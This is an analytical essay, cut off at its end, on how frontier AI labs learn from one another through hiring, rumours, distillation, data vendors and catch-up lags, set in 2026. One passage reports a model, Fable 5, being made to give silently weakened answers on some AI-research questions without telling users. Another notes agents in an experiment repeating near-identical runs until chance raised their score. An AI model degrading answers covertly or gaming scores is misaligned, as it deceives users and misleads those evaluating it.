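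Labs that pay well gain most when researchers move between labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Some people move to labs with less compute, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral.

The knowledge a researcher brings from a rival lab also goes out of date. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods become ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, someone who left a lab six months ago has missed roughly a threefold gain there. A lab that wants to keep up with a rival by hiring its researchers has to keep hiring them.

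The law does little to stop these moves. California voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so labs there rely mainly on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through former employees, but a federal judge dismissed the case on June 15, 2026. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI may not amend its complaint again, having already done so once without plausibly alleging that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information.

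That ruling concerned what xAI alleged, so secrets may still have passed between the labs. But it suggests that a lab will struggle to win such a case without evidence of what its rival knew. Proving that someone copied files is hard, and proving that a new employee steered colleagues away from an idea that had failed elsewhere must be harder.

### Rumour and the four-minute mile

Researchers at different labs also talk to one another. They might hear only a rumour that a rival is spending heavily on some idea, but they can hear it months before any product comes out. People who live near each other hear more of this talk, which favours the labs in the San Francisco Bay Area.

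Rumours are also unreliable. Epoch AI repeats two with only hearsay as evidence, one about how quickly Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model and another that Anthropic may have trained on data from DeepSeek's models. A lab that redirects its experiments because of a false rumour wastes compute it would otherwise have used on its own ideas.

A lab can benefit from learning that something works, even without any details. Sriramk, the website of technologist Sriram Krishnan, compares the labs to runners trying to break four minutes for the mile. Roger Bannister was the first to do it, in 1954, and five more runners followed within two years.

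A model release can help rival labs even if it discloses no method, because it is evidence that an approach works. Suppose a lab thinks an approach has a 20% chance of working, and success is worth four times the cost of trying. The expected return is 0.8 times the cost, so the lab doesn't try. Then a rival releases a model that plainly uses the approach, and the lab raises its estimate to 80%. The expected return is now 3.2 times the cost, and the rival has already paid for the risky test.

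The history of the mile does not clearly support the metaphor. John Landy, the second man to break four minutes, did so only 46 days after Bannister, but he had already run 4:02 in 1952 and would probably have broken four minutes soon anyway. Krishnan says the labs stay so close together because they compete intensely, draw on a similar pool of ideas, and have similar access to money and compute. Labs in that position would reach the same results at about the same time even if they learned nothing from one another.

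When several labs release similar models within a few months, some may have quickly copied another's method, or they may all have been doing the same research independently. Telling which happened requires knowing when each lab began working on the method, and labs seldom disclose that. The difference matters for estimating waste, because labs that copy skip much of the search, while labs that discover a method in parallel each do the search themselves.

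A public success can also make the labs' research more alike. Labs have reason to try different approaches until one works, but then the safest plan for each is to follow it, so alternatives that might have worked better get less compute. In the earlier overlap formula, ρ rises just after a breakthrough. This overlap helps the other labs catch up but may slow the next discovery.

### What a released product reveals

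A competitor can learn about a released model by testing it, timing its answers and looking at its price. Epoch AI used the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models to infer that they plausibly had several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Other analysts compare the words and phrases that different models use unusually often. One such comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, although Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence.

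In one well-documented case, a small academic team worked out how to build a system similar to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the exact architecture, the training objective or the refinements that made training work. Within seven months it had built RoseTTAFold, using about half as much training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

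The academics could therefore recover much of the performance from the outline, but not the last ten points. DeepMind published its full paper on the same day RoseTTAFold came out. If DeepMind had published seven months earlier, the academics could have skipped much of their reconstruction and started from a better system.

A rival can also use a released model as a research assistant. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments for its own models and work on their architecture. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict some of this help by having its newly released Fable 5 give weaker answers to certain questions about AI research without telling the user. The company estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down other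 people's research. After protests, Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible, and flagged requests now go to an older model.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, passes on a capability without the method that produced it. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

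In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, a faster start on a rival's new capability than any other channel allows.

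Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them. The numbers were much larger, but they covered different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
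| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a February 2026 memo, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. A White House official accused a Chinese company of distilling Fable, CyberScoop reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Three US security agencies had gone further earlier that month, describing distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy and naming six firms, according to CyberScoop.

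China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to a summary that accompanies CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

The exchange counts can't show that distillation is central to any company's strategy. Anthropic can see what leaves its servers, but it can't see how much of this data a rival trains on or how much the rival's model improves. Some of the exchanges were requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers, which those companies passed on to Claude. Anthropic also supports restrictions on chip exports to China and presents distillation as a reason to keep them, so it benefits if distillation looks important. Still, the number of exchanges makes it hard to believe that the companies thought them worthless.

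ByteDance, which isn't among the seven companies in Anthropic's September report, provides a rough comparison. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that this would slow their progress. The decision suggests that at least one well-funded competitor believed distillation would save time, though not how much.

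### How much distillation saves

Training one model on another's outputs takes a modest amount of data. DeepSeek trained its small versions of R1 on about 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI assumes that each of MiniMax's exchanges with Claude contained about 10,000 tokens. At that length, ten million exchanges would come to 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used.

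The results depend on the size of the student model and on the test. R1 scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems, and a student with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8%. On hard science questions with four options each, R1 scored 71.5% and the same student scored 49.1%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8% on the science questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Mathematical technique seems to pass to a small model more easily than broad scientific knowledge.

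Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on the science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on the mathematics problems. Other evidence covers a wider range of tasks. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, using distillation along with other improvements. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. These comparisons measure different things, and Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can produce several-fold savings on broad capabilities.

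A lab that wants a strong reasoning model probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning, even if it uses distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Distilled models may also do well on familiar tests but worse on other tasks.

A lab can also make its models harder to distill. In October Anthropic reported early results in which its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Withholding a model from the public is a more reliable defence. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it has never made generally available.

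Distillation mainly narrows the gap between the best model and the rest. According to Lawfare, Anthropic called the practice a massive subsidy from American research to foreign competitors in a letter to US lawmakers about Alibaba. Distillation improves the best available model only if the labs that use it spend their savings on new ideas and other labs learn of those ideas. Nobody knows, for example, whether distillation helped pay for Moonshot's work on Attention Residuals.

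### Data that several labs buy

Labs also learn from one another through their suppliers. A company that writes practice tasks for one lab finds out which skills the lab wants in its next model, and it can offer similar tasks to others. This can save money without anyone leaking a secret. If a dataset costs $10 million to make, five labs that each make their own spend $50 million, while a vendor can make it once and sell it to all five.

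Labs take the risk of leaks seriously. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a data supplier that also worked for several of Meta's competitors. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, then planned to leave, amid worries that Meta could learn about its rivals' research plans. If each lab uses its own supplier or makes its data in-house, the labs protect their plans but pay separately for more of the same data.

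There is also a market in other companies' model outputs. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The vendors got the conversations from intermediaries that people were using to access Claude. Buyers don't need access to Claude themselves, so banning their accounts wouldn't stop them.

### Whether copying can replace compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

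A smaller lab could take the lead only by inventing something new. Having less compute may push it towards riskier and more efficient designs, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention. But a lab with more compute can run more experiments, test ideas at larger scale and pay more for researchers. Epoch AI thinks larger labs are probably better placed to innovate, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed reasoning models and the modern transformer-based language model.

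Copying helps both sides because a small lab can reconstruct a leader's method and the leader can read the small lab's papers. Epoch AI cites an estimate from other industries that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value isn't the same as technical progress, but an effect of that size doesn't look large enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on exploration than on final runs, so copying hasn't eliminated their need to do experiments.

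Distillation favours the smaller lab, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. If it cuts the compute a lab needs by a factor of three to five, a tenfold gap in compute shrinks to an effective gap of about two to three times. Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't close the whole gap, but it doesn't rule that out, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

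That verdict is about which labs can catch up, and the effects on waste are different. When labs copy each other, the gap between them narrows little, but each can build on the others' discoveries, which makes parallel research much more productive. Distillation helps trailing labs catch up the most, but it probably does the least to advance the frontier. Several labs could therefore be close behind the leader while the industry still repeats a great deal of research.

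### What stays inside a lab

Negative results hardly spread, because a lab gains when rivals repeat its failed experiments. People who change labs take some of these results with them, but each person knows only a fraction of what their old lab has tried. That fraction is probably shrinking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at the company reached a record in August 2026, and notes that its compute had also grown. Unless most of the extra experiments succeeded, OpenAI now has more unpublished failures than before.

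Practical knowledge and research infrastructure also stay inside the lab. A training run on tens of thousands of chips needs software that schedules jobs, recovers from crashes and catches faults before they ruin the run. A published method includes none of this, and a rival can't distil it from a model's answers. OpenAI's researchers used to get help with such systems from colleagues, but they increasingly ask AI agents. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' help sessions for failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. If more of this knowledge ends up in internal tools, researchers who leave will take less of it with them.

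By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked. Eight hours of agent running time isn't equivalent to a day of a researcher's work, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Still, a lab with better agents may be able to turn the same ideas into working models faster than its rivals.

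How exclusive this advantage is depends on which models run the agents, because rivals can buy access to a public model but not to one that OpenAI hasn't released. OpenAI ran experiments on its Astra models in July and August, and from August 7 it confined them to more secure research environments. OpenAI doesn't say which models its researchers' agents used, so its account doesn't show that unreleased models gave it a lead. Epoch AI expects leading labs to gain more from using their own best models in research over the next few years, which could widen the gap even if everyone's share of compute stayed the same.

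While a lab keeps a model to itself, competitors can't distil it or study its behaviour, and they may not know that its new capability is possible. This is when they are most likely to spend compute on questions the lab has already answered. The charts of unreleased models that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2026 showed rivals how good the next models were, but not how to build them.

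## How quickly other labs match a breakthrough

OpenAI gave its rivals a similar hint on September 12, 2024, when it released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It reported that the finished version, o1, scored 74% on the AIME, an exam that helps select the US mathematics olympiad team, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Two charts showed that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question.

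OpenAI withheld almost everything else. It didn't disclose the model's size, the problems it trained on or how training scored its attempts, and the charts had no numbers on their compute axes. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. Competitors could have trained on the full text, and OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding it. Rivals knew that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, and how well, but had to work out a training method themselves.

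### Seven releases in under six months

By the end of February 2025, six other companies had released reasoning models.

| Date | Days after o1-preview | Model | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | 69 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | Showed users its full reasoning |
| November 28, 2024 | 77 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | Small, with public weights |
| December 19, 2024 | 98 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Built on a fast, cheap model |
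| January 20, 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek R1 | Public weights and a detailed recipe |
| January 20, 2025 | 130 | Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | Reasoned about images as well as text |
| February 17, 2025 | 158 | xAI Grok 3 | Built on a very large pretraining run |
| February 24, 2025 | 165 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Let users choose how long it thought |

DeepSeek's preview of R1 scored 52.5% on the AIME and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6%, so DeepSeek had caught up on that test in ten weeks. The full R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as the full o1, which OpenAI had released 46 days earlier.

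DeepSeek's paper on R1 explains how the company trained the model. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from its base model, V3, using only reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. R1-Zero attempted mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and training rewarded correct answers and a fixed layout. Although DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to over 70%, and its answers grew longer as it learned to recheck its work. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, had the resulting model write new training examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

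Moonshot's paper on Kimi k1.5 describes a similar method with different engineering. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot left out the second network that usually predicts how well the model will do. A few very long attempts can delay all the others during training, so Moonshot's system paused the long ones and resumed them in the next round. Moonshot also developed ways to transfer skills from a model that reasons at length to one that gives short answers.

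Google, xAI and Anthropic disclosed much less about their training. Anthropic did say it had focused less on competition problems and more on practical work. Outsiders can't tell whether these three labs used much the same method as DeepSeek or found a different one.

### Copying or work already under way

The labs that followed o1-preview, released in September 2024, did not start from nothing. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning method that February, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the middle of the year every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering.

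OpenAI's lead may also have begun before o1's release. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some people at the company saw a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems, as a possible breakthrough. If the main idea behind o1 already worked then, DeepSeek's preview came a year after that idea, though only ten weeks after o1's release. Because of the report, rivals also had a rumour to act on ten months before they could study o1 itself.

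Still, o1 probably changed what the other labs did. A lab with several promising ideas about reasoning now knew that one of them was worth a large training run. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If it did, it almost certainly had most of what it needed already. Rivals may well have done much of the early exploration in parallel, then used o1 to decide which part to scale up. Only their internal records would show how much searching o1 saved them.

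### What the repetition cost

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train R1, and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1. R1's total is mostly pretraining, and the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little additional compute for reasoning training. The tenfold gap therefore reflects the efficiency of DeepSeek's base model more than any compute saved by copying.

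DeepSeek later published figures for the reasoning stage alone. R1-Zero and R1 together took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million that V3 had needed. At $2 an hour that is $294,000, excluding the experiments that led up to those runs. If DeepSeek's total research compute bill was ten times as large, in line with OpenAI's ratio in 2024, it would have spent about $3 million, and six labs doing the same would have spent $18 million. American labs with larger models surely paid more, but even if all six paid ten times as much, the total would be under 4% of the $5 billion that OpenAI alone spent on research compute in 2024.

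Finding the recipe therefore took little compute by the industry's standards, but scaling it up took far more. xAI indicated that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, half of which would be about 60 times R1's entire training compute. If several labs run reinforcement learning at this scale on similar problems, they repeat far more work than they did when looking for the recipe.

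None of the six followers immediately threatened OpenAI's lead. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on December 20, 2024, a month before R1 came out. But the followers did add knowledge. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a model could learn to reason without any human examples of reasoning. It also found that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME after training on R1's answers, compared with 47% after learning by its own trial and error.

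DeepSeek also reported two failed approaches, which labs seldom do. It tried scoring each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, but found that steps are hard to define and judge, and that the model learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. It also tried searching systematically through many possible continuations, as game-playing programs do. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough model to guide the search. It cautioned that both ideas might still work for someone else. Labs that hadn't yet tried them could now start with DeepSeek's reasons for giving up.

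### Reproducing AlphaFold 2

RoseTTAFold, built by academics, was still about ten points less accurate than AlphaFold 2 after seven months. Its developers had trained it on just 64 chips for four weeks, according to Epoch AI. They knew more about AlphaFold 2's design than DeepSeek knew about o1's, yet DeepSeek came closer to matching its target. DeepSeek had far more compute, and it already had a strong base model and a suitable training method when o1 appeared.

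RoseTTAFold was useful for more than catching up with DeepMind. In 2023 the academics who built it adapted it into RFdiffusion, a system that designs new proteins. They could perhaps have built on AlphaFold 2 instead, since DeepMind released its code on the day they published RoseTTAFold. But by then they had their own system and understood it in detail, and that may justify a few months of duplicated work.

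### What it's worth to know the answer

An experiment with AI agents gives a rough idea of how much a known answer helps. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it or had internet access. Each had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments and a strong existing method to improve on.

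Sol's method recovered 15% of the human method's gain when given equal training time, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35% if the comparison ignores how much its method slowed training. Sol's gain also seems to have come from older techniques already in its knowledge. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better but still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the published method. Fable 5.1 started to build it too but gave up after several bad results. A human team could make the same mistake if it heard that a rival's technique worked, implemented it with a bug or the wrong settings, and concluded that the rumour was false.

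Owen and Bye infer that implementing an idea is a bottleneck, as well as having it. Even when they gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, it didn't match the original result. Newer models are more capable in general, which confounds the comparison with older ones. The comparison also covers only one method, and AI agents may be worse than experienced researchers at turning a description into working code. Still, this evidence is a reason to doubt forecasts in which a leaked idea immediately helps every lab as much as it helped the first.

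### Why catching up takes less compute

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 on Epoch AI's capability index in February 2025, after training that took an estimated 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Three months later an updated R1 scored 142.2 with 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about an eighth as much. (The margins of error on both scores are several points wide.)

A follower needs less compute than the leader because it can skip approaches that the leader's success has made unattractive, use methods that other labs have since published, and distil models that have already reached the level it wants. The leader had to run large tests of ideas that might not have worked.

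Catch-up efficiency therefore differs from frontier efficiency. Catch-up efficiency is how fast the compute needed to reach a known score falls. Frontier efficiency is how much the best model that the leader can train with the compute it has improves because of better methods. An informal estimate based on models from 2023 to 2025 found that the compute needed for a given score fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. A forecaster who applied those rates to the frontier would probably greatly overestimate the pace of progress.

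Catch-up rates also depend on which model reached the score first. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 that December with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated compute. Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, which made it easy to match with much less compute, even though no lab's methods improved a hundredfold in those five months. OpenAI's o3 had reached almost the same score earlier, but there is no compute estimate for it, so the comparison uses Grok 4.

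A catch-up rate also implies a lag. If the compute needed for a score falls g-fold a year, and a follower's training run is k times smaller than the run that first reached the score, the follower can match it after

12 × log(k) ÷ log(g) months.

The informal estimate gives a lag of 7 to 10 months for a training run with a tenth of the compute. R1 took just over four months to match o1-preview, with roughly a tenth of the compute. That is faster than the estimate, as one would expect after a breakthrough that rivals were already close to making.

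### Lags in late 2026

Most measurements of the lag compare the best models with public weights to the best closed ones. Raschka counts the days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high as an open model to the release of the open model's weights. By this count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it had reached 93 days on December 3. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71.

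The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch AI's index made up of security tests. The best open model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), as Mantell and Stewart report. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 on a wider range of subjects.

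| Source | What the tests covered | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Longer cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | Five fields, including mathematics and software | DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |

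It isn't clear whether followers are getting faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading model of each. Each match took about half as long as the one before. Open models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the current era of AI agents. But three eras is a small sample, and the tests changed with each one. AISI also found that the cybersecurity lag had narrowed, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. But Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months in an earlier estimate to four months since January 2026.

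Estimates of how quickly R1 matched o1-preview depend heavily on the choice of tests. Raschka puts it at 130 days, or just over four months. Cloutier and colleagues find that R1 was still 12.1 points behind at that time and that DeepSeek closed the gap only with the updated version in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

### What the benchmarks miss

Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are. A developer can train its model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test, and the model will then do better on the test than on the work the test is meant to measure. CAISI tried to avoid this by including two tests that developers couldn't have trained on, one of them its own. It estimated a lag of 8 months, the longest in the table, although that estimate also concerns a different model.

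The gap is also wider on longer tasks, as AISI's two results for the same model show. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but it performed significantly below the newest leading models on cybersecurity, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office, open models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

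Release dates can also understate the lag, because a leading lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who also consider a possible delay of 114 days between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable. If a leader waited 114 days to release its model and a follower released its own as soon as it was ready, a 95-day gap between releases would mean a 209-day gap between the finished models. The longer gap matters more for research, because the leader can start using its new model to help build the next one as soon as training ends.

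Release dates can also make a follower look slower than it was. If Anthropic did reproduce a reasoning model in two weeks, most of the 165 days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out went to turning the result into a product.

### The tie at the top

The leading labs hardly lag behind each other. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and that it set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI can't have studied Fable 5.2, copied its methods and trained a new model in eight days, so both companies must have been working towards that level for months, whether by repeating each other's research or by making different discoveries of about the same value.

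The two models' strengths suggest at least some difference. Hong found Astra 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on the tasks from Epoch AI's office. Astra leads on the harder professional tasks that Kan and colleagues use, but they judge it bad at software engineering. These differences could come from different research, or just from different choices about which practice tasks to buy.

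## Whether rivalry raises total investment in research

Rivalry may change how much AI labs spend on research in total, as well as how much of that research is repeated. OpenAI and Anthropic each paid for their own research to reach the same level, and people who call this wasteful usually treat the industry's total budget as fixed. But suppose a sole lab would spend $100 billion on research and repeat nothing, while several competing labs would spend $200 billion between them and repeat 40% of it. The competitors would still pay for $120 billion of new work.

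If a share r of the competitors' research is redundant, they do more new work than the sole lab only when their combined budget is more than 1 ÷ (1 − r) times the sole lab's. This threshold is 1.7 times at 40% redundancy and 3.6 times at 72%, the share in the extreme case where four labs only repeat OpenAI's experiments.

### Losing customers and finding investors

Customers can easily switch labs. At a trade show, the writer Cory Doctorow asked makers of AI gadgets what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices, and all of them said they could switch with a click. *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026) compares a lab to a railway company that can never stop laying track because its rivals keep opening faster lines next to its own.

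According to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead over every other model in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 labs had beaten the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers. OpenAI's best model was still first, but people preferred its answer to that of Google's best model only 55% of the time. OpenAI had released seven updates in less than 20 months and cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%. Several of its updates came shortly after another lab had taken first place. This timing shows that OpenAI was watching its rivals, but not that it did more research because of them, since a lab can hold back a finished model until a rival takes the lead.

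Anthropic's share prospectus is more direct evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to develop the next generation of AI. A company selling shares has reasons to make its research sound essential, but it risks lawsuits if it misleads investors.

Having several labs also gives investors more companies to back. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction, and Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023. Seventeen months later, xAI had one of the three best models. If OpenAI had been the only lab, some of the money behind these companies would probably have gone to OpenAI, and some would have stayed out of AI research, though nobody knows how much. The amount a lab raises also isn't the amount it spends on research. According to Mowshowitz,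 Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it.

### Paying more for the same chips

Some of the extra spending buys no extra research. Suppose the labs can buy a million chips this year at $30,000 each, and competition among them pushes the price to $40,000. Their spending rises from $30 billion to $40 billion, but they still have a million chips. The same happens when labs outbid each other for a researcher who would have worked at one of them anyway.

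*Open vs. closed models*, by the asset manager Vontobel, describes profits that fit this pattern: a leading chipmaker earns gross margins well above the industry's historical norm, while most labs report operating losses. High prices eventually lead manufacturers to make more chips and students to train as AI researchers. In the short run, though, spending in dollars overstates how much rivalry adds to research.

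Measures of physical capacity avoid this problem. OpenAI's data centres used about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so its spending did buy much more computing power. But Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole, so part of their growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips.

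### When copying makes research unprofitable

Rivalry can also reduce research spending, because a lab earns less from a discovery that others soon copy. Whether a new model is worth developing depends on how much more the lab would earn with it than without it. The next table gives an invented example in which a new model costs $3 billion to develop and becomes obsolete after a year. While a lab's model is better than its rival's, the lab earns profits at a rate of $8 billion a year before development costs. If the rival's model is just as good, a price war cuts that rate to $1 billion a year.

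| Situation | Year's profit with the old model ($ billion) | Year's profit with a new model ($ billion) | Gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Close rival, which matches the new model after 9 months | 1 | 6.25 | 5.25 |
| Close rival, which matches the new model after 3 months | 1 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

The lab develops the new model only in the middle case. Without a rival, it already earns a good profit from its old model and has little reason to replace it. With a rival that copies the new model within three months, it can't recover the cost. In this example, the lead has to last just over five months for the lab to recover what it spent on research.

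In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994. They found that patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell, with the peak where profits were roughly 5% of sales. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, explains this "inverted U" by arguing that competition gives a company a reason to get ahead, but also shrinks the profits that pay for research and makes it easier for rivals to catch up.

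The pattern may not be general. Hashmi (2013) repeated the analysis on American manufacturers and found only a mildly negative relationship. Even if the curve applies to AI, it's hard to say where the labs are on it. Korinek and Vipra thought that prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models, which would put the labs far along the falling side of the curve. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

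Copying also makes each dollar of research more useful to everyone else. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen used data on American companies from 1981 to 2001 to estimate that additional research returned about 21% to the company that paid for it and 55% to society. Society gained more from the knowledge that spread to other companies than those companies lost in sales to the innovator. If frontier labs resemble these companies, they spend too little from society's point of view, and rivalry that pushes them to spend more could do good despite some waste. But they might spend less if their results spread faster, because more of the benefit would go to others.

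AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, did a lot of research without close competitors. Its profits paid for Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. But Corrigan notes that the company held back inventions such as the answering machine for fear of damaging its own business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists found that this increased follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%. AT&T had already made those inventions, so this gain doesn't show whether it would have funded the research if it had expected to license the patents for free.

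### The July 2026 dispute over open models

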